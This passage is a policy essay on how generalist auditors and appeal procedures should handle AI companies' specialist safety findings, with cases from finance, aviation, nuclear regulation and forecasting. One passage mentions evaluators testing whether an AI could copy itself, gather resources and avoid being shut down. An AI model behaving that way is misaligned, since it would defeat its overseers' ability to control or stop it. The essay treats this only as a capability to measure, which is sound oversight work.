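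Disputes also take time, and somebody has to decide whether the model can be released in the meantime. If raising a dispute suspends the release, the auditor can in effect temporarily block it. If it doesn't, the panel may be ruling on a model that millions of people already use.

Companies could avoid some of these disputes by defining, before an audit, how they will respond to particular results, as Stein and colleagues advise. If the company in the uplift example had promised to hold back the model whenever the upper end of the 95% interval exceeded 2, nobody would need a panel to decide how to respond to an upper end of 2.3.

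### What the calculation leaves out

Specialists who know that a generalist can block their findings will start to write for the generalist, and the calculation does not account for this change. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes how keeping an audit trail disposes people to keep producing accounts that auditors can check. A biologist might choose a multiple-choice test with a tidy confidence interval over a laboratory exercise that was more relevant but harder to document. The auditor would then reject fewer findings because the files looked better, but more of the findings could be wrong.

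Power argues that auditing doesn't inherently undermine what an organisation values, and may enhance it. For example, a biologist who has to write down for an auditor why volunteers would fail at a later step might discover that the reason is weak. But a company might become careless because it expects the auditor to catch its mistakes.

The most important omission is probably errors that the auditor and the specialists share. Suppose that three of the five wrong findings rest on an assumption that the auditor also holds, perhaps because both learned it from the same published research. If the auditor can't catch those three and still has a 40% chance of catching each of the other two, the overall chance of catching an error falls from 40% to 16%, and H must exceed about 11.9 times D before blocking is worthwhile. An auditor who checked only the company's records wouldn't notice this drop,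 because nothing in the records would look wrong.

The harm from delaying a release also depends on how long the delay lasts. A two-week delay for a better analysis does much less harm than a six-month one, and it may produce information that is useful for later models. A long delay could help a less careful competitor, which might increase the danger the auditor was trying to prevent. An auditor who can block a release only until the company fills a specific gap in its analysis will therefore do less damage when mistaken than one who can block it indefinitely.

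## What has happened when generalists reviewed specialists?

Nobody has measured how often generalist auditors find real mistakes in the work of an AI company's specialists, or how often they reject work that is sound. Generalists have reviewed specialists in other fields for years, and some of the results are on record, but the evidence is patchy and shows who was right in only a few cases.

### Financial auditors and valuation specialists

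Company accounts contain many figures that nobody can look up, such as the current value of a business the company bought five years ago. Accountants estimate them with models, and small changes in a model's assumptions can change the estimate a lot. In one simple formula, a business is worth next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate (the return investors require) and the growth rate. If the business will generate $10 million in cash next year, a discount rate of 10% and growth of 3% make it worth about $143 million. Rates of 9% and 4%, which a valuation expert might also call reasonable, make it worth $200 million.

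Auditors often can't judge such rates themselves, so they bring in a valuation specialist. A lead AI auditor who hires a biologist is in a similar position.

In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers outside specialists that an auditor hires. The auditor must assess the specialist's licences, experience and reputation, and may not use anyone without enough skill. The auditor must check whether the specialist has ties to the client, and agree with the specialist beforehand on who will test the data, the assumptions and the methods. The auditor has to check more of the work when the specialist is less objective.

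If the specialist's conclusions seem to contradict the client's figure, the auditor must do more work or ask the specialist to do it, but the rule doesn't settle whose view prevails. The auditor can't just drop an awkward finding, but a conflict with the auditor's understanding of the company is a listed reason to ask for more work. A specialist who disagrees with the auditor may therefore face more questions than one who agrees, even if their work is equally good.

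PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) describes separate rules for specialists who work for the client. An AI company's own biologists would belong in this group. PCAOB's *What Was Changed* describes the board's amendments, which strengthened the requirements for evaluating these specialists' work and took effect after the research discussed below began.

The international standard, ISA 620, makes the auditor solely responsible for the opinion, even after hiring an expert. The auditor must understand the expert's field well enough to define the work and evaluate the results. If the auditor gives a clean opinion, the report may not mention the expert unless the law requires it. This rule is meant to keep readers from thinking that the expert shares the responsibility, but it also means they can't learn from the report that an expert objected.

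Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, interviewed 28 experienced auditors about how they work with valuation specialists. The specialists did many of the hardest parts, such as judging whether the client had chosen a suitable valuation method, and the auditors drew the overall conclusion about the accounts.

Twenty-four of the 28 said that the audit team edited and finalised the specialist's memo. Much of this was rewriting for clarity, but auditors also deleted passages that contradicted the rest of the audit file. One manager said he wouldn't want a specialist's memo to include expectations about the client's business that differed from those the audit team had documented. Griffith points out that deleting a specialist's concerns also hides them from the next year's team.

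Auditors also controlled what specialists saw. One partner sent the client's valuation report to the specialist only after going through a few drafts himself. A specialist who gets selected information from the audit team is more likely to agree with the team.

Ten of the 28 auditors, by contrast, described relying on a specialist's work without reviewing it extensively, in some cases because they didn't know enough to review it. A lead auditor can therefore defer too much to a specialist on one part of an estimate and override the same specialist on another.

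Auditors sometimes had good reasons to overrule specialists. One manager described specialists who would keep working on a difference of $100,000 when the threshold for an error that mattered was $5 million. The auditor understood better than the specialist how precise the figure had to be, which is closer to a judgment about acceptable risk than to a technical one. The auditor was probably right, but a small difference can be a sign that the client's assumptions are all biased in the same direction.

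In a later paper, *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (2019), Griffith drew on interviews with 14 valuation specialists as well as 28 auditors. She again found a tendency to make the specialists' work conform to the auditors' views, and concluded that auditors used specialists to create "comfort, but not insight".

Griffith relied on what people remembered and were willing to tell her. She didn't compare the specialists' original memos with the edited ones, so her interviews can't show how often an auditor removed a correct warning.

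In one case where the outcome is known, specialists at the accounting firm KPMG documented problems in the accounts of New Century Financial, a mortgage lender. The audit partner, a generalist, ignored their findings and let the company file its accounts without fixing the problems. New Century later had to restate those accounts, as Griffith recounts in Wisconsin School of Business' *Auditors* (2017). The dispute was about technical inference. Griffith calls the case extreme, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

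### When auditors listen to a specialist's warning

Griffith also ran an experiment in which auditors reviewed a client's biased estimate of what a business was worth. In a memo, a specialist accepted the client's discount rate and long-term growth rate as reasonable. For some of the auditors, the specialist also noted in the memo that the rates were at the aggressive end of the range. As with the $143 million business, two rates that are each acceptable can together produce a value that is far too high.

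The auditors decided whether to recommend that the client adjust its estimate, then rated the expertise and objectivity of whoever had prepared it. Griffith divided the auditors into those who gave low ratings and those who gave high ones.

| How credible the auditor found the preparer | Recommended an adjustment, no caveat | Recommended an adjustment, with caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Less credible | 39% | 55% |
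| More credible | 22% | 13% |

The caveat seems to have helped only the auditors who already had doubts about the client. Those who trusted the client did less about the bias in the estimate, even though all four groups rated it as about equally biased, between 5.6 and 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

The results are less certain than they look in the table. Griffith analysed the answers of 77 auditors, or about 19 per group, and the rise from 39% to 55% could easily be due to chance. The gap between 55% and 13% is much harder to explain by chance. She also didn't assign the auditors' trust at random. She found no sign that effort, experience or knowledge accounted for the ratings, but the auditors who trusted the client may have differed in some other way. In a second experiment, with a different sign of risk, auditors again made full use of the specialist's comments only when something else had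 alarmed them.

An AI auditor who has worked with a company for years and respects its safety team could react in the same way. Suppose an outside biologist accepted each assumption in the invented uplift study but added that all of them tended to lower the estimated uplift. The auditor might read the acceptance carefully but treat the addition as a formality.

### New York's hiring algorithms, checked twice

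In New York City, two public bodies reviewed the same companies and got very different results. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and compares the rates. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that this measures only one kind of bias.

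The law requires little of auditors besides independence. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors need no official approval. They must be impartial, must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The definition doesn't mention expertise, although auditors make some statistical decisions, such as whether there is enough real data for a statistically significant audit or whether to use test data instead. The city sets no standard for either.

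An employer doesn't have to stop using the tool after a bad audit result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The employer must publish a summary of the results, so the auditor's power is to inform the public.

The New York State Comptroller, whose staff audit government bodies of all kinds, reviewed how well DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 up to June 2025. DCWP had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether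 companies had posted the required information.

DCWP could have done better with the resources it had. It had written an enforcement workbook but didn't use it for these reviews. It also didn't ask the city's technology office to help decide whether companies had broken the law, even though it had an arrangement with that office and had acknowledged that its own technical skills were limited, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

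All 17 violations were only potential, and one company can account for several, so they don't show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. DCWP declined to investigate them fully and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. A reviewer who lists every doubtful case will also list more cases than a reviewer who lists only clear breaches. Still, DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. As part of this, it promised to strengthen its reviews of bias audits. The Comptroller's auditors probably corrected some errors, mostly in procedure and measurement.

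But DCWP's reviewers weren't specialists in hiring algorithms either, so this was one group of generalists correcting another, apparently by checking more carefully. The case is good evidence that careful auditors can find faults in procedure and published statistics, but very weak evidence that they could correct an expert. One of the Comptroller's most damaging findings required no knowledge of AI. Staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

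Both reviews of the 32 also started from companies that had published an audit, so they would have missed any employer that decided the law didn't cover its tool and published nothing. *Null Compliance* looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may have used no such tool, but an outsider can't tell which. Anthropic's rule on external review has the same weakness, since it depends on how the company classifies its own model.

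DCWP has since hired people with technical training. In September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The division covers all of DCWP's work, including pricing and delivery workers' pay, so it may spend little time on hiring algorithms.

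### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have technical competence and proven expertise in risk management. In the first round, published in late 2024, the companies mostly hired large generalist firms. Google and Meta chose EY, TikTok chose KPMG, and X chose FTI Consulting. The foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specialises in auditing AI systems.

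Some of the duties are procedural, such as giving users a way to complain. Others require the auditor to judge whether a platform has properly assessed and reduced its risks to children or elections, which takes technical inference and a view about acceptable risk. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Several of the first overall opinions were negative, but readers can conclude little from that alone, because a platform with one minor breach gets the same overall result as one that neglects a serious danger to children.

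A platform that receives an opinion other than "positive" must, within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation, but must justify doing so and describe any alternative measures it has taken. Anthropic's policy has no such "comply or explain" rule for its reviewers' recommendations.

The arrangement forces both sides to put their reasons in writing, but it doesn't show who was right. The Digital Services Act doesn't routinely provide anything like the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, so a platform that rejects a recommendation may be correcting a generalist's mistake or ignoring a good objection. Someone with access to the platform would have to redo the work to find out which.

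### Forecasters and experts on AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a direct contest between generalists and specialists on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 80 experts on AI or other threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

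The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions about AI now have answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts on those questions with what happened. Three of the questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests by mid-2025, and one was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

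| Question | Probability experts gave to what happened | Probability superforecasters gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions, although they also underestimated AI progress. The answers all depended on how fast AI improved, so the questions are closer to one test counted four times. Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but a single question favours them by only roughly between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Across all resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

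Letting a panel of superforecasters override the experts on AI progress in 2022 would have made the forecasts worse. The disagreement was about technical inference. The superforecasters may have done worse because they tend to start from how often things happened in the past, which works well until a trend speeds up. A generalist auditor who has watched many alarming predictions fail could make the same mistake about a new model.

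The experts' success in predicting benchmark scores doesn't show that they are right about extinction, since they could still be wrong about whether AI systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the experts' views may partly reflect who becomes an expert.

The institute looked for the source of the disagreement in a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent about eight weeks on the question. At the end, the worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were 40% and 30%, so much of the dispute was about how soon things might go wrong.

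The generalists and specialists both looked for earlier events that would change their minds. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. An outside evaluator could thus help settle such a dispute by measuring what an AI can do, without having to overrule either side.

Most specialists underestimated AI progress in a later study by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and thought it would rise to 1.5% if an AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts didn't expect an AI to do this before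 2030. But when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in April 2025.

Those experts knew much more about epidemics than an auditor would, but a generalist could have corrected their error by asking them to test current models. The disputed fact was a measurement, and training in biology was no particular help in guessing it.

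### Managers and engineers at the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and relies on Boeing employees to do much of the checking for it. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated. Its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists.

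FAA specialists feared that fragments from a disintegrating engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable and leave the pilots unable to control the rudder. Boeing argued that a redesign would be impractical, and FAA managers accepted the existing design. On the 787, Boeing removed copper foil that protected part of the wing against lightning. FAA specialists rejected the change, but managers approved it after Boeing appealed. By then Boeing had already built about 40 aircraft without the foil.

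FAA managers often have engineering backgrounds, so they were generalists only by comparison with the people they overruled. The rudder dispute was mostly about acceptable risk. The two sides disagreed about whether the danger of an engine fragment cutting a cable was large enough to justify a redesign, though nobody denied that it could happen. The lightning dispute also involved a technical judgment about how well the remaining protection would work.

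In both cases the managers yielded to the company. The two crashes don't prove the managers wrong, because neither the rudder cable nor the lightning protection caused them. But the managers had overruled findings of danger, which is riskier than overruling findings of safety.

Boeing made MCAS, the software that contributed to both crashes, more powerful during development, and important FAA specialists never had complete information about how it worked. Giving those specialists the final word would have helped little, because they couldn't object to a change they didn't know about. An AI company's biosecurity team would be in the same position if another team gave a model new tools after the uplift study without telling it.

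After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Although the specialists' estimate was alarming enough, the decision about how much risk to accept in the meantime was wrong.

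### What carries over to AI

The New York result should apply well to AI audits. An auditor who reviewed a company's records from scratch could probably find a lot, including whether the company had consulted its own experts.

Griffith's findings also apply fairly directly to a lead AI auditor who hires specialists. As a precaution, the lead auditor could keep each specialist's first memo, unedited, in the audit file, and read the specialists' concerns before hearing the company's explanation of them. Nobody has tested whether these steps would help, but they would take little effort.

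Valuation specialists, however, use methods that have been around for decades, so an auditor can gradually learn enough to question them. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months, and the biosecurity survey suggests that this happens even to specialists if they don't keep testing new models. An AI auditor should therefore be more willing than a financial auditor to ask a specialist when they last checked an assumption, and less confident about suggesting a better one.

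AI auditors will also get less feedback. New Century had to restate its accounts, and the forecasting questions had answers within three years. If an auditor delays a safe model, people may never learn that it was safe.

The same lack of feedback distorts the record in other fields. Congress investigates aircraft crashes and the press covers accounting failures, but nobody investigates an engineer's needless objection that delayed a safe aircraft by three months. The known cases therefore include many ignored warnings and few false alarms, whatever the true proportions. They give some reason not to let a generalist dismiss a specialist's warning, but they don't show how often a generalist would block a sound release, and the case for a veto partly depends on that.

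An overseer that tested auditors on planted problems could estimate this rate by mixing in sound safety findings, without telling the auditors which were which. If an auditor wrongly rejected ten of 100 sound findings, their true error rate would be between about 5% and 18%. That range is wide, but the test would give much better evidence than any of these five fields provides.

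## How can a disputed finding be appealed?

If an auditor wrongly rejects ten of every 100 sound safety findings, companies will have good reason to want a way to correct those mistakes. A company's biologists may also want a way to appeal when a manager or an auditor dismisses a danger they think is real.

A company can appeal against its auditor, a specialist can appeal against the manager or auditor who overruled them, and either can take the dispute to a regulator or a court. The procedures differ mainly in who decides, what that person knows about the subject, and what happens to the product during the appeal.

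### When a company appeals against its auditor

In the EU, a notified body that suspends, restricts or withdraws an AI system's certificate must give its reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The article also requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, but doesn't specify who must set it up, who hears the appeal, what they must know or how long they may take.

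Some other EU product laws do make someone responsible for appeals. The Cyber Resilience Act requires member states to ensure that an appeal procedure exists, according to Springflod's *Appeal against decisions of notified bodies* (2024). A British schedule, *Operational obligations of notified bodies*, requires notified bodies to give clients a contractual right to appeal refusals, restrictions, suspensions and withdrawals.

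If AI companies get their right of appeal through a contract, the notified body will probably hear the first appeal itself. Certification bodies already work this way under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. The standard makes the certification body responsible for every stage of an appeal, but the people who handle the appeal must not have carried out the audit or made the original decision.

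European Accreditation's *Question 45.7 ISO/IEC 17021-1, Cl. 7.1.2* (2023) advises that people who handle appeals should be as competent as those who make certification decisions. The *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-2:2016* (2021), which the Philippine trade department (DTI) uses to assess certifiers, sets a modest requirement for those decision-makers, that they understand the standard and can evaluate an audit's results. ISO/IEC 42006 lets the decision-maker be less specialised than the person who reviewed the audit file, so an AI company could appeal on a technical point and get an answer from someone who knows less about it than the first reviewer did.

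The certifier DQS gives appeals to a separate technical reviewer, preferably the manager of the relevant programme. An appeal doesn't delay the withdrawal of a certificate. DQS treats an objection to an auditor's individual finding as a complaint, not an appeal. A company that disputed the auditor's reading of a confidence interval might therefore have to complain first and appeal only after losing the certificate. Certifiers must publish their appeals process, but they generally have to keep a client's case confidential.

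The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has a more developed procedure. Contractors that hold certain sensitive information must show that they meet 110 security requirements, usually by hiring a private assessment firm. Under the federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, a contractor that fails a requirement can offer new evidence during the assessment and for ten business days afterwards, provided the firm hasn't yet delivered its findings report. This probably settles many disputes that would otherwise become appeals.

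The assessment firm hears the first appeal. A certified assessor who was not on the original team manages it, according to eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, the official online text. Either side can then take the matter to the Cyber AB, the programme's only accreditation body, for a final decision. The Cyber AB's *Appeals Process* (2024) sets out what happens next:

- The appellant has 21 days to file, and the original decision stands in the meantime.
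- At least three people who had no part in the matter hear the appeal. The Cyber AB may choose them for their expertise but doesn't have to.
- The appellant gets a recorded video hearing and can bring a lawyer.
- The board decides by simple majority. It must act "in a timely manner", but it has no deadline.
- The parties receive the result in writing. If the appellant loses, it can't appeal against the same decision again.

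The Cyber AB's employees and directors can't sit on the board that hears appeals against its own accreditation decisions, but this ban doesn't cover a contractor's appeal against an assessment firm. Members of appeals committees must disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of the programme's work for a year after they leave, according to eCFR's *Accreditation Body*.

The first stage relies on the firms being competent, but in January 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reported weaknesses in the process for authorising them. *CMMC accreditation body proposes changes to appeals process, conflicts-of-interest policy* (Friedman, 2024) reported that the Cyber AB had suggested involving the defence department in appeals. Under the final rule, the department receives the records of appeals but doesn't decide them. However, it can assess a contractor itself, and its results override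 an existing CMMC status.

An optional rule on expertise is tolerable in CMMC because assessors check a contractor's defences against a fixed list of requirements. The same rule would be much riskier in a dispute about pathogens, where the board might have to judge whether the requirement measured the danger at all.

### When an assessor and the specialists disagree

In some disagreements between a generalist and a specialist, European laws on medical devices and railways require one side to explain its position in writing. Neither law provides an appeal in the strict sense.

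Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must submit its assessment of the clinical evidence to the European Commission before certifying certain high-risk devices, including many of the riskiest implants. The Commission passes the assessment to a panel of independent medical and technical experts, which has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion and 60 days to deliver one. The panel considers, among other things, whether the device is new in a way that could have a major effect on patients.

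The notified body must take the opinion into account, but it still makes the decision. If the panel finds the evidence too weak, the notified body may, for instance, advise the manufacturer to limit the device to certain patients or carry out further studies. If the notified body doesn't follow the panel's advice, it must fully justify its decision, and the Commission publishes the opinion and the justification, except for confidential material.

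Some of the financial auditors Griffith interviewed deleted awkward passages from specialists' memos. With publication, they could still have overruled the specialists, but readers would have known. But the manufacturer can't start this procedure, so it can't use it to challenge a notified body that refuses a certificate.

Railway companies have more freedom. When a company plans a significant change to the railway, such as a new signalling system, Regulation 402/2013 requires an independent assessor to check how the company has identified and controlled the risks. The assessor must understand risk management and the relevant part of the railway, but the company's engineers often know more about the change.

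The company decides whether and how to follow the assessor's report. It must justify and document any disagreement with the report, then declare in writing that it has reduced every identified risk to an acceptable level. If the change needs official authorisation, the national safety authority generally can't demand further checks unless it can show a substantial safety risk.

The railway rule would require Anthropic to answer METR's reviews, which it doesn't currently promise to do. But the rule doesn't require a company to publish its reasons, so an AI company could reject a serious warning with a weak explanation that only its own staff and perhaps an official would read. Publishing the exchange, with confidential details removed, would fix this with little extra work.

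### When a manager overrules a specialist

Both of those systems handle disputes between organisations, but a biologist whose chief executive releases a model against her advice has to challenge her own employer.

NASA's rules for managing space flight programmes include a procedure called formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, or ask for a higher-level review if they think the matter is important enough. The two sides write down together the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends, then present this to the next level of management. A dissenter who loses can keep appealing up to the Administrator, who heads the agency.

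Writing the document together is a good idea because a manager often hears about a disagreement only from the person who won it. The agreed facts would also help a generalist see how much of the dispute remains once both sides accept the same measurements.

NASA also has "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whose funding and reporting lines are separate from those of the project they oversee. A project manager who disagrees with one may continue work at risk while the dispute is unresolved, but must inform the next level up. Letting work continue is sensible while engineers can still change the design, but much less so on the day of a launch.

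In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the space shuttle Discovery. They were worried about foam breaking off the fuel tank, which had caused the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials accepted his decision and didn't appeal. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

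The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a launch with a one in 50 chance of disaster would also usually go well. The disagreement was partly about acceptable risk. The officials objected to endangering the shuttle, while Griffin, an engineer himself, weighed that danger against the drawbacks of more delay. Everyone at least knew who had made the decision and why.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a differing professional opinions programme for its staff. An employee submits a written disagreement with an agency position. A panel, usually of three people, reviews it, and the employee can propose names for one seat. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides the case. The employee can appeal that decision to a more senior official. At the employee's request, the agency can make the case file public after removing sensitive information.

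Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme in July 2013. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner could show otherwise. The agency rejected his view in May 2014 and his appeal that September, and the reactors ran throughout the process, which took about 14 months.

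Neither case shows how often dissenters succeed, and a success rate would be hard to interpret. If managers rejected nine dissents out of ten, they might be ignoring good warnings, or staff might be filing many weak dissents. Managers may also change a decision early because they expect a dissent, and a count of formal cases would not include those changes. It would be more informative to have outside specialists review a random sample of rejected dissents some years later, when more facts were known.

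Anthropic already has some of what such a system needs, including a way for staff to report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. But a biologist who thought executives had followed every rule and still misjudged a model would have no breach to report. She would need a procedure like NASA's, with a named person who had to answer her.

### Taking the dispute to a regulator or court

California's shutdown proposal of November 2026 would give the state the strongest role. Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. According to UA.News, the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction suspending the order while the case continued.

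Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. If the danger came from a model's access to the internet, for instance, they might have to cut that access and leave the rest of the service running. The California Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance.

CalMatters describes the power as one for cases where companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Companies would also have to develop verified procedures for shutting their models down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Without such procedures, an immediate order could take days to carry out. (A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Law360's *Proposed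 AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.)

Judges would probably concentrate on whether officials had compelling evidence and whether a milder measure would have been enough. They would not need to know anything about pathogens or cyber attacks. But the second question can be quite technical, so both sides would bring experts, and the judge would face the problem Goldman described, of a novice deciding which expert to trust.

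A recent case gives a rough idea of the timing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A judge refused a preliminary injunction 66 days later, on 5 March, and the law stayed in force throughout. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and hadn't shown that it was likely to win.

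A shutdown would be much more urgent than a disclosure rule, and a court can issue a temporary order within days. A developer could also describe its losses precisely, which might help it more than hypotheticals helped xAI. But if a court took 66 days, a mistaken order could keep the model offline for a large share of its useful life.

The proposal lets the developer go to court but doesn't seem to give the same option to an auditor or a specialist who thinks officials were too slow to act. They would have to persuade the officials instead. Auditors would be well placed to do this because the state would receive their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the advisers also want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would help a biologist who had resigned after being overruled.

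The European Commission can also ask a member state to suspend or withdraw the status of a notified body that no longer meets its requirements, and can do so itself if the member state fails to act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This could protect later companies from an incompetent assessor, but it wouldn't by itself reverse the disputed decision.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who may start it | Who decides, and what they know | What happens meanwhile | Time | What becomes public |
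|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 44 | Not specified; presumably the provider | Not specified | Not specified, but a product refused a required certificate stays off the market | No limit stated | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The certifier's client | Someone at the certifier who had no part in the case and is competent to make certification decisions | At DQS, withdrawal of the certificate goes ahead | No fixed limit | The procedure, but normally not the case |
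| CMMC, first appeal | The contractor | The assessment firm; a certified assessor from outside the team manages the process | Not specified | No limit stated | Nothing; the defence department receives the records |
| CMMC, final appeal | The contractor or the firm | At least three board members; subject expertise is optional | The decision stands | 21 days to file, no deadline to decide | Nothing; the parties receive the result |
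| Medical device panel | The notified body, which must consult for certain devices | The notified body, after specialists advise it | The device waits for its certificate | Up to 60 days | The opinion and any reasons for departing from it |
| Railway assessor rule | The company, by rejecting part of the report | The company, which has its own engineers | The company may proceed, subject to any authorisation it needs | No limit stated | Nothing required |
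| NASA formal dissent | A member of staff | Successively higher managers, often engineers | The manager may continue at risk | No fixed limit | Nothing required |
| NRC differing opinion | An employee | A senior manager, after a panel advises; then a more senior official | The agency's position stands | About 14 months in Peck's case | The case file, if the employee wants it released and the agency clears it |
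| California's proposed order | The developer | A judge, who hears from experts | The order stands unless the court suspends it | Not specified; 66 days to a first ruling in xAI's case | Usually the court's ruling |

### The uplift dispute under two designs

In the invented uplift study, the best estimate was well below the company's twofold danger threshold, but the 95% interval included that threshold. Suppose that the biologists call the model safe because they believe the volunteers would fail at a later, harder step, and that the auditor can block their finding and does so.

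Under rules like those of CMMC, the dispute might go as follows:

1. The company has ten business days to provide more evidence. Its biologists write down their argument about the later step. The auditor can't judge it and keeps the block.
2. The company appeals to the auditor's firm. A colleague from outside the team confirms that the interval includes 2 and rejects the appeal.
3. The company takes the case to a board of three within 21 days. The members are a lawyer, a cybersecurity assessor and a statistician. The model stays unreleased.
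4. The board votes unanimously for the auditor, because the study didn't rule out a twofold uplift. The company can't appeal again, so it starts a larger study. Nobody else learns what the biologists argued.

Under rules like those for medical devices, a different group of people would examine the same files:

1. The auditor sends its assessment to a panel of outside biosecurity specialists, along with the company's evidence.
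2. Within 21 days, the panel agrees to give an opinion.
3. By day 60, the panel reports that the later step does stop most untrained people, and that the model gave little help with it. It recommends release on the condition that the company blocks one category of laboratory questions and tests the later step again.
4. The auditor can accept this advice or keep the block and justify doing so. Either way, the public can read the panel's opinion.

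In the first version, the model stays off the market until the larger study is finished, which could take many months. In the second, the company could release it with a restriction after about two months. The first board answered the statistical question correctly but did not address the question that mattered most to the biologists.

Suppose the biologists are wrong about the later step. The first board would still block the model, so it would reach a good result without finding the mistake. The specialist panel would be more likely to find the mistake, but if it shared the biologists' assumption, it would recommend releasing a dangerous model. The model would then be blocked only if the auditor was willing to defy the panel in public.

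It would make sense to choose the appeal body based on what the two sides disagree about. A board of experienced auditors can handle a missing record or a misread interval quickly and cheaply. A dispute about the biology should go to biologists, and the auditor should have to respond to their opinion in writing.

### Do appeals favour the company?

An AI company can afford lawyers and expert witnesses, and it holds nearly all the data. An auditor may have a small budget and may need the same company's cooperation next year. The company can also create pressure by going ahead with its plans, as Boeing did when it built 787s without the disputed lightning protection.

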